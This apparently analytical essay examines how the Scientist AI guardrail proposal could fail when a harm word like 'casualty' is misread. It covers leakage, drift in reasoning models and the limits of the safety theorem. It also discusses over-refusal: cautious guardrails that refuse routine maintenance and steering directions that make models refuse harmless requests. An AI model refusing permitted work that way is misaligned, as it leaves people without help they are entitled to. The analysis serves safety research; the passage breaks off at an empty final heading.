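*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts may not have the meanings people expect. It measures leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the network's estimates of them, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the second classifier does better, the estimates must contain information that the true concepts don't. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), models that represent each concept with a richer set of numbers tend to leak more.

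A Predictor could develop a similar fault if it used the probability of "injured" to forecast hospital bills. Giving treated patients a probability of 0.99 and untreated patients 0.6 would improve those forecasts, even if the evidence of injury were equally strong for both groups. Designers of a concept bottleneck can at least compare its concepts with labels, but most of a Scientist AI's latent variables have no labels.

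The Scientist AI design includes a partial defence. When the system uses the Explainer's statements to work out an answer, it draws a value of true or false for each one and averages the results over many draws. With a single statement of probability q, the average is

```
answer = q × (answer if true) + (1 − q) × (answer if false)
```

Changing q from 0.0001 to 0.04 moves the answer by at most about 0.04, so small differences between probabilities can't act as a code as they did for the digits. Some concept bottleneck models get a similar benefit by rounding each concept to yes or no.

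The defence is incomplete because the final step can presumably still use the original question, so it doesn't have to depend on the named statements. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats this kind of bypass as a direct route for leakage. The Explainer also chooses which statements to propose and how to word them, and those choices could carry information. If it tended to write "casualty" for treated patients and "victim" for untreated ones, the words would gradually come to mark a distinction they don't mark in English.

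### When training changes what words mean

Researchers call this kind of change language drift, and they have observed it when training language agents to complete a task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) trained agents to translate a message through an intermediate language and rewarded them only for successful communication. The intermediate messages drifted away from natural language. Adding a reward for fluent-looking text reduced the drift somewhat but did not preserve the meaning, partly because it encouraged common grammatical words. Tying the messages to images preserved the meaning best and led to the most successful communication.

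In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) separated changes in the form of messages from changes in their meaning. Direct training on reward changed the form most. Penalties for departing from the original language model limited both kinds of change. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate the copy's messages. This also reduced drift, and it improved performance on the task.

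These studies used older and simpler systems, but the problem has returned with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that training that rewards only a correct final answer sets no upper limit on how far the reasoning can depart from human language, whereas training a model to imitate fixed examples does set one.

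They also trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using both reward training and imitation, with five runs of each method per model, or 30 runs in all. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten different points and asked three other models to guess the final answer from the partial reasoning, without seeing the problem. A negative score in the table means reasoning from reward training was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation.

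| Model | Best version from each run | Versions with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen hardly drifted. Before training, it already answered about 61% of the problems correctly, counting either its first or its last attempt, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning to do something new. In one example, a model had to use the price of grooming a dog, but its reasoning referred to the price of the dog. A reader who took those words literally would misunderstand the calculation.

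They tested only small models on one dataset, so the figures are weak evidence of how severe drift would be in a large system. They also prove that limiting drift must limit the reward a model can earn. This result is weaker than it sounds because their measure counts a model as drifting when it becomes nearly certain of the correct answer, even if every word in its reasoning keeps its meaning. They acknowledge that the measured drift can come entirely from changes in the answers, and they have not yet tested the result in experiments.

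A Scientist AI would train on a fixed dataset, without rewards for the effects of its answers, which removes the main cause of drift in these experiments. The proof about imitation is also reassuring, but it applies to text that the model has examples of, and the Explainer gets no correct examples of most latent explanations. Training favours an explanation if it helps to predict the records, much as reward training favours any reasoning that leads to the right answer.

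Bengio and colleagues can reply that the Predictor must assign consistent probabilities to the same sentence wherever it appears, a constraint that the reasoning models didn't have. The 2019 translation experiment suggests that the kind of constraint matters, since pressure to produce natural text did not preserve the meaning, while images kept it closer to the original. For "injury", measurements of lung function or examinations of people with no medical records would do more to preserve the meaning than more paraphrases from the same reports.

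A prototype could also start with words whose meanings have already drifted. The guarantees require training from scratch, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an early version might come from fine-tuning an existing model. If designers started with a reasoning model trained on rewards, they would have to check whether its words for harm still had their ordinary meanings.

### Whether the safety theorem would count a misreading

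In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues argue that if some meanings drift, isolated mistakes are no more dangerous than other isolated prediction errors. In their view, drift becomes dangerous only if it lowers the estimated risk of H in a coordinated way, across enough decisions to keep a harmful plan going. They expect this pattern to be as rare as any other that makes a Predictor dangerous.

Whether the theorem covers a misreading depends on how it measures danger:

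```
a(Q) = max{ 0, logit Pₙ(H | do(deploy Q with its guardrail))
               − logit Pₙ(H | do(always abstain)) }

Q is dangerous if a(Q) > A_safe
```

The posterior Pₙ determines the expected harm of the answers that the Predictor Q selects. A_safe is the maximum extra risk that the designers will accept over a whole deployment.

Suppose the factory's venting schedule is the only request in the deployment, α is 1, and A_safe is 2. For each of the Predictor and the posterior, "injures" could cover all injuries or only recorded ones.

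| Posterior counts | Predictor counts | Schedule | a(Q) | Theorem's classification | Training loss on this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All injuries | All injuries | Withheld | 0 | Not dangerous | None |
| All injuries | Recorded injuries | Released | 3.96 | Dangerous | Some |
| Recorded injuries | Recorded injuries | Released | 0.69 | Not dangerous | None |
| Recorded injuries | All injuries | Withheld | 0 | Not dangerous | Some |

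The appendix's argument applies when the Predictor's interpretation of H is wrong and the posterior's is right. If both count only recorded injuries, the schedule goes out and the workers next door get hurt, but the Predictor does not count as dangerous under the theorem. Training would even penalise a Predictor that counted all injuries, because only matching the posterior gives zero loss.

The rarity argument doesn't help with a misreading that is also in the posterior. Ordinary training moves the network towards the posterior, so the network can acquire the misreading without a chance error or a reward for causing harm.

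Designers would not discover the problem by calculating the total risk under an ideal guardrail that used the posterior itself, because the calculation relies on the same variable for H. In the factory example, that total risk is 0.69, well within the limit of 2.

Even when only the Predictor misreads H, the error may be less rare than the appendix suggests. A more detailed version of the theorem bounds the share of dangerous Predictors at a given level of loss by an exponential:

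```
share ≤ exp( K + K_μ + ln N − d·Ψ )
```

The term d·Ψ represents how rare the required pattern of errors is, and it has to be much larger than the other terms. K covers features of training that happen to favour dangerous Predictors, K_μ covers a bias in their starting values, and N is the number of patterns that could cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that d·Ψ can collapse if the harmful errors lie in common directions that hardly change the loss. A misreading that matters only for unrecorded injuries could be an error of this kind. Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, which should make such errors increase the loss more, provided that the posterior rests on a correct reading of those questions.

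Their best reply to the problem of a shared misreading is semantic coverage. The posterior has to explain all the data, including sentences about unreported injuries, so the intended reading should keep some weight. If it kept 20% of the weight, the estimated chance of an injury after releasing the schedule would be 1.16%, and the guardrail would withhold the schedule. If a faulty Predictor released it anyway, a(Q) would be 2.46, and that Predictor would count as dangerous under the theorem.

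This reply is convincing for familiar injuries, which people discuss in many ways, but weaker for a harm that nobody has described. In both cases it assumes what the naming argument was meant to support. The theorem can't supply independent evidence for that assumption, because its measure of danger is meaningful only if the posterior's interpretation of H is already acceptable.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior's ability to recognise the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". They treat this mainly as a question of whether the data contain enough information. But a posterior could have ample information about the workers next door and still leave their injuries out of H. To detect this omission, somebody would have to identify the injured workers without relying on the posterior's own variable for "injury".

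## Acting on several readings of a harm term

Even if a Predictor assigns some probability to the intended reading of a harm term, designers have to decide how much that reading should affect the guardrail's decisions. A guardrail that uses only the most likely reading ignores the rest, and one that refuses whenever the Predictor predicts harm under any conceivable reading would approve almost nothing.

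### Three readings of one request

Suppose a hospital asks for a plan to move its files to a new server overnight, and H is "the move causes a casualty". The move is very unlikely to injure anyone physically. But it has a 20% chance of wiping the only copy of a patient's speech-implant settings, and it will probably interrupt somebody's treatment for a few hours. The Predictor is unsure which of these events would be a casualty:

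| Reading of "casualty" | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily: someone dies or suffers a physical injury | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Lasting loss: also includes losing an ability for good, such as speech | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Setback: also includes any interruption of treatment | 0.02 | 0.9 |

For simplicity, this guardrail refuses any plan whose probability of harm is above 0.05, instead of comparing log-odds. It could calculate that probability in several ways:

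```
most likely reading:                    0.001                    release

weighted average:                       0.90 × 0.001
                                      + 0.08 × 0.2
                                      + 0.02 × 0.9  = 0.035      release

worst reading with weight above 0.05:   0.2                      refuse
```

If the designers would call a patient who lost her speech a casualty, the true probability is 0.2, and only the worst-reading rule makes the right decision. (The 2026 guardrail uses the weighted average, but because it works in log-odds, it would still refuse here if the risk without the move were 0.1%.)

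Now suppose the Predictor's set of readings leaves out lasting loss. The other two weights rescale to 0.978 and 0.022. The bodily reading is now both the most likely reading and the only one with weight above 0.05, so the most-likely-reading rule and the worst-reading rule both use its value of 0.001. The average falls to 0.021. All three rules release the plan, since even the worst-reading rule can only guard against readings in the set.

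### A cautious bound on harm

In their 2024 paper on Bayesian oracles, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. That member may be outvoted, but if the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability can't be higher.

Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the paper weights them by their posterior probabilities. It proves one bound for independent data, meaning records drawn separately from the same unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm.

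1. With enough data, the true theory has more weight than any other.
2. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's product.
3. The chosen theory has no more weight than the true theory, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough. In the hospital example, the products are 0.0009, 0.016 and 0.018, so the guardrail picks the setback reading and refuses at 0.9. It would do the same if the lasting-loss reading were missing, but only because the move interrupts treatment. It would also refuse a lot of routine maintenance for the same reason.

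Step 1 also assumes that no two theories make identical predictions about the data. Readings of a harm word can easily violate this assumption. For example, "injured" and "recorded as injured" predict the same data as long as the records are accurate. Suppose two such readings have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 that no amount of data will change, and they give a plan harm probabilities of 0.03 and 0.2. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.027 and 0.020, so the guardrail uses 0.03 and releases the plan, even if 0.2 is right.

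A second bound avoids this problem. It holds even when theories make identical predictions or the source of the data changes over time. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a set fraction, called the cutoff, of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives.

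```
If  cutoff < δ × (prior weight of the true theory),
then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every request at every time,

    true probability of harm  ≤  highest probability among the theories kept
```

The bound holds because misleading evidence is unlikely to reduce the true theory's weight by much. The chance that this weight ever falls below a tenth of its starting value is at most a tenth, and the same rule holds for any other fraction.

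With a cutoff of 0.05, the hospital's guardrail keeps the bodily and lasting-loss readings and drops the setback reading. Suppose lasting loss is the intended reading and its prior weight was also 0.08. A 95% guarantee then requires a cutoff below 0.004, which brings back the setback reading and raises the estimate to 0.9. At 0.05, the theorem guarantees the bound with less than 37.5% probability. This figure is a worst case, and the guardrail would do better if the data never shifted weight between the readings.

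### An experiment with exploding bandits

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling problem in which an agent tries to earn high rewards by choosing among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action has ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. The agent starts by giving equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible lists. The reward for an action is the number of listed features it has, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average value of the best action, the device explodes, which kills the agent and ends the episode.

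The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and varied the probability of harm at which each guardrail rejected an action.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Averages over theories | No deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at looser ones |
| Worst theory kept, cutoff near 0 | Few deaths, but little reward because it rejects almost everything |
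| Worst theory kept, cutoff near 1 | Rarely rejects anything, frequent deaths |
| Largest product | About as cautious as a cutoff near 0 |

Even perfect knowledge doesn't help much at a limit of 0.1, because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

With middling cutoffs, the worst-theory guardrail had no consistent advantage over averaging. Sometimes it earned less and died more often, and sometimes the reverse. With high cutoffs, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The theorem allows this, because each list starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would need a cutoff below 0.00005. The experiment clearly shows the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but the true list is always among the 1,024, so it doesn't test what happens when the truth is missing.

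### If the intended reading is missing

Both bounds require the true theory to have some prior weight. For a guardrail, at least one theory under consideration must therefore combine a correct account of the world with the intended reading of the harm word. The 2026 proposal relies on a similar assumption, called semantic coverage.

Bengio wrote in February 2024 that missing hypotheses are the serious danger, while spurious ones only make a system refuse too much. Missing hypotheses are also hard to discover, because a network seldom generates a hypothesis to which it assigns a very low probability, so sampling from it won't reveal that the probability is wrong. He suggested using a more exploratory generator and making sure the AI considers every theory people have written down. This would cover the dispute about wiped databases, since governments have published their positions, but not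 a kind of harm that nobody has written about.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises the bound on these grounds. The forum LessWrong's automated screening rejected the paper under a ban on text written with language models, so its argument has to be judged on its merits. It argues that the guarantee is void if the true theory is missing, and that the guarantee has no approximate version. To check that the theory is present, designers would have to verify that the system's world model is adequate, which is much of what they wanted the guarantee for.

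The objection is right about the harm bound but overstates the problem with the posterior. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the weight moves to the available theories whose predictions are closest to the truth, so a system could still forecast well. But the theory with the best forecasts may use the wrong reading of "casualty", so good forecasts don't make the bound valid.

The posterior can also be confident without good reason. In one of the paper's examples, a coin is fair, but the system considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads or that it favours tails. If both theories assume a 60% bias, 12 more heads than tails makes the odds about 130 to 1 for the first theory, and 12 more tails than heads reverses them. As the flips continue, the system keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

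The charge of circularity is strongest for a complete world model. Designers can find out that a Predictor ignores one reading of "casualty" without checking its physics or economics, but only if that reading occurs to them.

### Whether several models would reveal the ambiguity

Designers could look for missing readings by training several Predictors and comparing their probabilities of H for unusual requests. Repeating a training run with a different random seed can produce models that have equal test scores but behave quite differently on unfamiliar data. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) uses this variety to build an ensemble from many accurate models. Disagreement among the Predictors would be a useful warning, but models trained on the same records can share a misreading, so agreement would be weaker evidence.

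Experiments with coding models show that agreement between a model's answers can be misleading. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and sampled up to 25 answers per task. On average, the answers were 2.79 times as inconsistent as with the original descriptions, so the models often produced several interpretations. But on a large fraction of tasks, they settled on a single interpretation, so comparing their answers would not have revealed that the description was incomplete. They also often missed the correct interpretation, and on one benchmark, drawing more samples did not solve this.

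Language models that write code aren't approximating a Bayesian posterior over meanings, so a Predictor might do better. The gap was much smaller on two benchmarks whose descriptions included sample inputs and outputs. This suggests that designers should give a harm predicate examples, such as "a patient who permanently loses the ability to communicate is a casualty".

### Asking a person

A guardrail that detects a disagreement between readings of a harm term could ask a person what the term covers. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes eight research topics, including this kind of querying, which it calls inductive ambiguity identification. The paper retells an old story about a US Army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The photographs of Soviet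 tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness instead. A better system would have detected that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asked how to classify them.

"Knows What It Knows" learning, or KWIK, formalizes this idea. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels it has received so far. If these hypotheses nearly agree about a new case, the learner gives an answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person labels the case. Under suitable conditions, the learner makes no serious mistakes and requests only a limited number of labels.

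In the hospital example, asking the designers two questions would be enough. If they say that permanent loss of speech is a casualty, that rules out the bodily reading. If they also say that a two-hour interruption of treatment is not a casualty, that rules out the setback reading. The guardrail would still refuse the server move, at 0.2, but it would no longer refuse maintenance just because it interrupts treatment. Avoiding such unnecessary refusals is the main advantage of asking over assuming the worst.

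The questions have to be about the right difference. *Inductive ambiguity* describes how the tank network might ask about the wrong one. It could show people meaningless images of medium brightness, be told that none of them is a tank, and then classify an image as a tank only if it shows bright sunshine. The answers would have refined its mistaken classification without testing an alternative. Similarly, a guardrail with only the bodily reading might ask whether bruises and scratches are casualties, but never ask about speech.

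For causal models that fit the same observations, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proposes looking for the cheapest intervention on which two candidates disagree. A similar search could pick out the wiped implant as a case to ask about. Waiting for such a case to turn up by chance can take much longer. A proof in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) uses the fact that labelled examples identify the correct hypothesis once they include a case from every pairwise disagreement:

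```
chance of missing one of those cases  ≤  M (M − 1) (1 − s)ⁿ
```

M is the number of hypotheses, n is the number of random examples, and s is the share of cases on which the two most similar hypotheses disagree. With three readings as hypotheses and a share of 1%, designers would need 477 labelled examples to bring this bound below 5%. If the two most similar readings disagreed on only one case in a million, designers would need about 4.8 million examples.

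They also need trustworthy answers about those cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies how to stop an agent from learning a proxy instead of its true goal. Its method doesn't require knowing the proxy in advance, but it does require training in situations where the proxy and the goal differ and the reward is reliable. The paper acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. A person may have no settled opinion on whether a harm word applies, and would then have to decide when asked. A guardrail should also ask about the outcome, not just the plan, since someone who sees only a plan to copy files may not realise that it could leave a patient unable to speak.

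KWIK also assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct, so a KWIK learner can't ask about a reading outside its set of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. One variant that relaxes the assumption of a correct hypothesis may need exponentially many answers. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes a less demanding condition, called a grain of truth. The system's prior must give every hypothesis at least a fixed fraction, 1/k, of the probability that the correct prior would give it. This allows many errors in the prior but prevents it from giving the intended reading zero weight.

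### Narrow concepts of safety and of harm

Taylor and colleagues also propose conservative concepts, which stay close to the examples that defined them. Suppose an AI has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates them might also count a uselessly tiny screwdriver as a screwdriver, and it would be cheaper to make. A conservative concept would exclude it but still allow new, ordinary screwdrivers.

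Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the idea with numbers. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits these examples, but so does "prime numbers between 3 and 19", which admits far fewer new cases. Whether the narrower rule is safer depends on what the concept is for. Suppose each number stands for a plan, and a guardrail has to judge plan 9, which is odd but not prime:

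| 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of | "Odd numbers" | "Primes between 3 and 19" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plans | Release plan 9 | Refuse plan 9 |
| Harmful plans | Refuse plan 9 | Release plan 9 |

A narrow concept makes a system cautious when it defines what is safe, but reckless when it defines what is harmful. In MIRI's example, which is of the cautious kind, a system rejects some perfectly good sandwiches so that it never accepts a toxic one. But H describes a harm, so a narrow concept of "casualty", something like the bodily reading, would allow the hospital's plan.

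Designers would therefore have to apply conservatism to "the move causes no casualty". Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could consist of the unambiguously positive cases. Applied to "no casualty", this would allow only plans that are safe under every plausible reading, so it would amount to the worst-reading rule and have the same weakness if a reading were missing.

Conservatism about plans may help more with missing readings. Arbital suggests that a system could flag any step that differs from those in approved plans and show it to a person. Overwriting the only copy of a medical file might be flagged, even if no available reading of "casualty" covered the loss. Arbital warns, however, that a powerful search could find a dangerous plan that looks ordinary.

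### The price of caution

The hospital's decision depends on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.10, the guardrail uses only the bodily reading and releases the plan. At 0.05 it refuses at a harm probability of 0.2, and at 0.01 it refuses at a probability of 0.9. The lowest cutoff doesn't improve this decision, and it would also block a request to reschedule a routine scan if rescheduling had a 90% chance of interrupting someone's treatment.

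Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. They also note that finding the set of theories above the cutoff is much harder than approximating the posterior, so the cautious rule requires more computation as well as causing more refusals.

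The decision can depend on how finely the Predictor divides its readings. Suppose it splits "lasting loss" into "permanent loss of speech" and "permanent loss of any ability", with a weight of 0.04 each. Both give the server move a 0.2 probability of harm, so the weighted average doesn't change. But neither reading reaches the cutoff of 0.05, so the guardrail releases the plan. Designers could prevent this by adding up the weights of all readings that give a probability of harm above the limit. Here the total is 0.10, so the guardrail would refuse the plan. The theorem's guarantee would still hold, because if the true theory is in that group, the group weighs at least as much as the true theory.

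No cutoff helps with a reading that nobody has thought of. Designers could reserve, say, 6% of the weight for "some other reading", but they would have to assign it a probability of harm. If they assumed the worst, this entry alone would exceed the cutoff and the guardrail would refuse every request. If they chose a low number, it would never change a decision.

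## Testing whether a harm term is grounded

Cautious rules can't make up for a reading of "harm" that a Predictor lacks, so designers have to find out which readings it has. Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests, most of which compare the Predictor's answers to related questions. They report no results from these tests, and they list stress-testing their assumptions about meaning as future work. The experimental evidence below therefore comes from ordinary language models, not from a Scientist AI.

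### Comparing answers to related sentences

A Predictor should give a sentence the same probability as its paraphrases and translations. Its probabilities for "there is a casualty" and "there is no casualty" should add up to 100%, because one negates the other. It should never give "someone loses a hand" a higher probability than "there is a casualty", because the first entails the second.

A Predictor can misread a word and still pass all of these tests. In the valley where a storm has shut the register office, opening the dam's gates brings a 5% chance of an injury but only a 0.1% chance of an entry in the register. The table compares a Predictor that counts every injury with one that takes all the usual words for harm to mean harm entered in the register.

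| Statement about the valley | Counts every injury | Counts registered injuries |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a casualty" | 5% | 0.1% |
| "Someone is hurt" | 5% | 0.1% |
| "There is a casualty", in French | 5% | 0.1% |
| "There is no casualty" | 95% | 99.9% |
| "The register lists a casualty" | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first four rows are consistent in both columns, so a paraphrase, translation or contradiction test would pass both Predictors.

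Entailment tests can catch the error if "casualty" is the only term with the narrow meaning. When records fail, the Predictor might put the chance that someone in the valley loses a hand at 1% and the chance of a casualty at 0.1%. These can't both be right, because anyone who loses a hand is a casualty. In an ordinary week, with the register office open, it might put the chance of a lost hand at 1% and of a casualty at 5%, and so pass the test. Testers therefore have to ask about situations in which records fail.

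Bengio and colleagues also propose checking factual queries against queries about what somebody has claimed. Their probabilities should be close when reporting works and differ when it breaks down. If the probability of a casualty matched the probability of a register entry even in the valley, "casualty" would probably mean "registered casualty". But this comparison could miss a Predictor that takes "casualty" to mean an injury that a doctor treats, because treatment can happen without a register entry.

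### Changing one fact at a time

A minimal pair, two texts that differ in only one respect, can distinguish readings more directly. In the first text, a threshing machine takes off a farmer's hand and a clerk enters the accident in the register. In the second, the clerk is away and nobody enters it. A Predictor that counts every injury should put the probability of a casualty near 99% for both texts. One that counts only registered injuries would give about 99% for the first text and about 1% for the second.

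Testers also need pairs in which the register entry stays the same but the injury disappears, for example because the farmer invented the accident. Otherwise a Predictor that always answered "casualty" would pass.

Each pair tests only the difference its author thought of. If the farmer goes to hospital in both texts, the pair can't show whether the Predictor counts only treated injuries. Testing that would require another pair that varies the treatment, and no list of pairs covers an alternative meaning that nobody has thought of. A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, would also pass the farmer's pair, because anyone who reads the text knows about the hand.

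The tests should also use the exact sentence that the guardrail uses, because wording affects how "injury" is understood. A story about a farmer suggests the everyday sense, while the harm predicate about the factory may suggest the narrower sense used in safety reports. The tests should include plans whose outcome the text does not state, since a guardrail has to forecast injuries.

If the Predictor gives a low probability of injury for such a plan, testers can ask about the steps that lead to the injury. Suppose it gives a 5% chance that vapour burns a sleeper's lungs but only a 0.2% chance that the emissions injure someone. Then it has the relevant information but doesn't count the burns as an injury. If it gives 0.2% for both, it may lack the information, or the meaning of "burns" may also have shifted to "burns that somebody records".

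A Scientist AI might allow a cleaner version of the minimal pair. The 2026 design requires the Predictor to handle interventions on its own outputs, and its training could include other interventions. Designers could then ask the Predictor for the probability of a casualty if somebody closed the register office and changed nothing else. The probability should barely change, because closing the office doesn't affect whether people are hurt, but it would fall almost to zero if "casualty" meant a register entry.

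These tests compare the Predictor with itself or with human-written text. Bengio and colleagues also suggest testing it on factual queries about subjects that the training data cover mostly through claims. Designers could do this with real injuries by training a prototype on lung scans from some towns and only nurses' notes from others. They would withhold scans of people in the towns with only notes who had never seen a doctor, then compare the Predictor's answers with those scans. This would test how well it extrapolates from treated to untreated patients, at least for injuries that a scan can show.

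### A small test set

A test set for "casualty" and "damage" could include familiar cases, cases where the record doesn't match the actual harm, and cases that nobody considered when writing the harm predicate.

| Kind of case | "Casualty" | "Damage" |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A cyclist breaks her leg in a crash | A storm tears the roof off a barn |
| Harm without a record | A worker without papers burns his lungs and tells nobody | Damp rots the floor of a cabin that nobody visits again |
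| Record without harm | A man invents a back injury to claim insurance | A driver claims for a dent that his car never had |
| Unforeseen | Doctors cool a healthy man without his consent and revive him, unharmed, after forty years | A repair erases ten years of learned habits from a household robot that still works |

Suppose the set for each word has 40 familiar cases (half of them without any harm), 40 minimal pairs, and 20 unforeseen cases. Half the pairs vary only the record and half vary only the harm. A Predictor that follows the register gets all 40 familiar cases and one case in each pair right, so it scores 80 out of 120, or 67%, on the familiar cases and pairs. On a random sample of accidents of which only 1% went unrecorded, it would score 99%. Testers should therefore report the pairs separately and count a pair as correct only if both answers are right, which gives this Predictor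 0 out of 40.

Forty correct pairs would still be modest evidence. If the pairs are a random sample of such cases, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. Testers would need 299 correct pairs to bring this limit below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Even then, the limit would not apply to an agent that searches for the cases that fail.

The unforeseen cases have no answer key, so a panel has to judge them. Suppose 50 people read all the facts about the robot, including what its owner lost, and 28 (56%) call it damaged. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Asking everyone again a week later would help separate real disagreement from careless answers. Marti and colleagues repeated their questions about finches for the same reason. Testers should write these cases after the training data are complete and keep them unpublished,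 because otherwise the Predictor's training data may include discussion of them.

The Predictor should then give a probability for the harm predicate itself. Forecasting the panel's vote would test how well it predicts people, and it could do that perfectly while the predicate had a different meaning in the guardrail. If it gives "the robot is damaged" a probability of 1% when informed people are divided, that counts against semantic coverage. A probability near 50% would be reasonable, provided that the Predictor gives probabilities near 0% or 100% in familiar cases. This condition rules out a system that answers 50% to everything.

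The pattern of errors matters more than the total. A few scattered mistakes might come from poor calibration, but if the predicted probability of harm drops whenever nobody records the injury, that is strong evidence that the Predictor has misread the term. We would have good evidence that the term is grounded if the Predictor kept the right answer when only the record changed, changed its answer when the harm changed, and was unsure about the cases that divided the panel. The same would have to hold for other proxies, such as medical treatment, complaints and insurance claims.

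Designers can base the pass mark on the guardrail's decisions. In the factory example, a Predictor would pass only if it assigned the intended reading a probability of at least about 1.5%, the level at which the guardrail withholds the schedule.

### Harm concepts in current language models

Bengio suggested comparing the world model's meaning of harm with an ordinary language model's. A mismatch would be a useful warning, but a match would be weaker evidence because both systems would have learned from much the same text. The comparison would also be only as good as the ordinary model's own concept of harm, which researchers have studied mostly through users' requests.

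Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether models represent a request as harmful or merely as something to refuse. They gave public collections of harmful and harmless requests to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly refused or complied. At the end of the prompt, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

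The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction, which is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and a similar direction for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding either direction to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction.

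To tell the two effects apart, the researchers appended a question about whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model made more likely to refuse should answer "No", while one made to perceive more harm should answer "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". *HARC* (2026) finds a similar separation in five model families, though its size varies between layers.

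A detector based on the harmfulness direction caught 42–75% of harmful requests whose persuasive wording had led the models to comply, compared with 0–18% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to screen requests. It caught 94% of the plainly worded harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 55% of those that Qwen2 had accepted.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) are much more sceptical about such detectors. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the collections used in training, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two other collections of harmful requests.

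In what amounts to a minimal-pair test, the researchers also replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers rephrased the requests without changing their content, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the combinations they tested. The probes also often flagged innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing and vocabulary of the harmful collections.

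These results are stronger evidence against the probes than against the models. Wang and colleagues mainly used activations from the last position in the last layer, while Zhao and colleagues combined activations from all layers at the end of the request. A model could represent harm somewhere that a badly placed probe would miss. Even so, a designer who had seen only the 98% result would have trusted a probe that failed on both paraphrases and minimal pairs.

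Research on translation offers more encouraging but limited evidence. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. At the model's eleventh layer, the harm directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English. A probe identified the language from that layer only 40% of the time, compared with 99.6% at the first layer. The model therefore seems to use much the same harm direction in every language tested. But the separation between harmful and harmless prompts was weak, and a shared direction could still represent something other than harm in all of them.

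### Harmful requests and harmful outcomes

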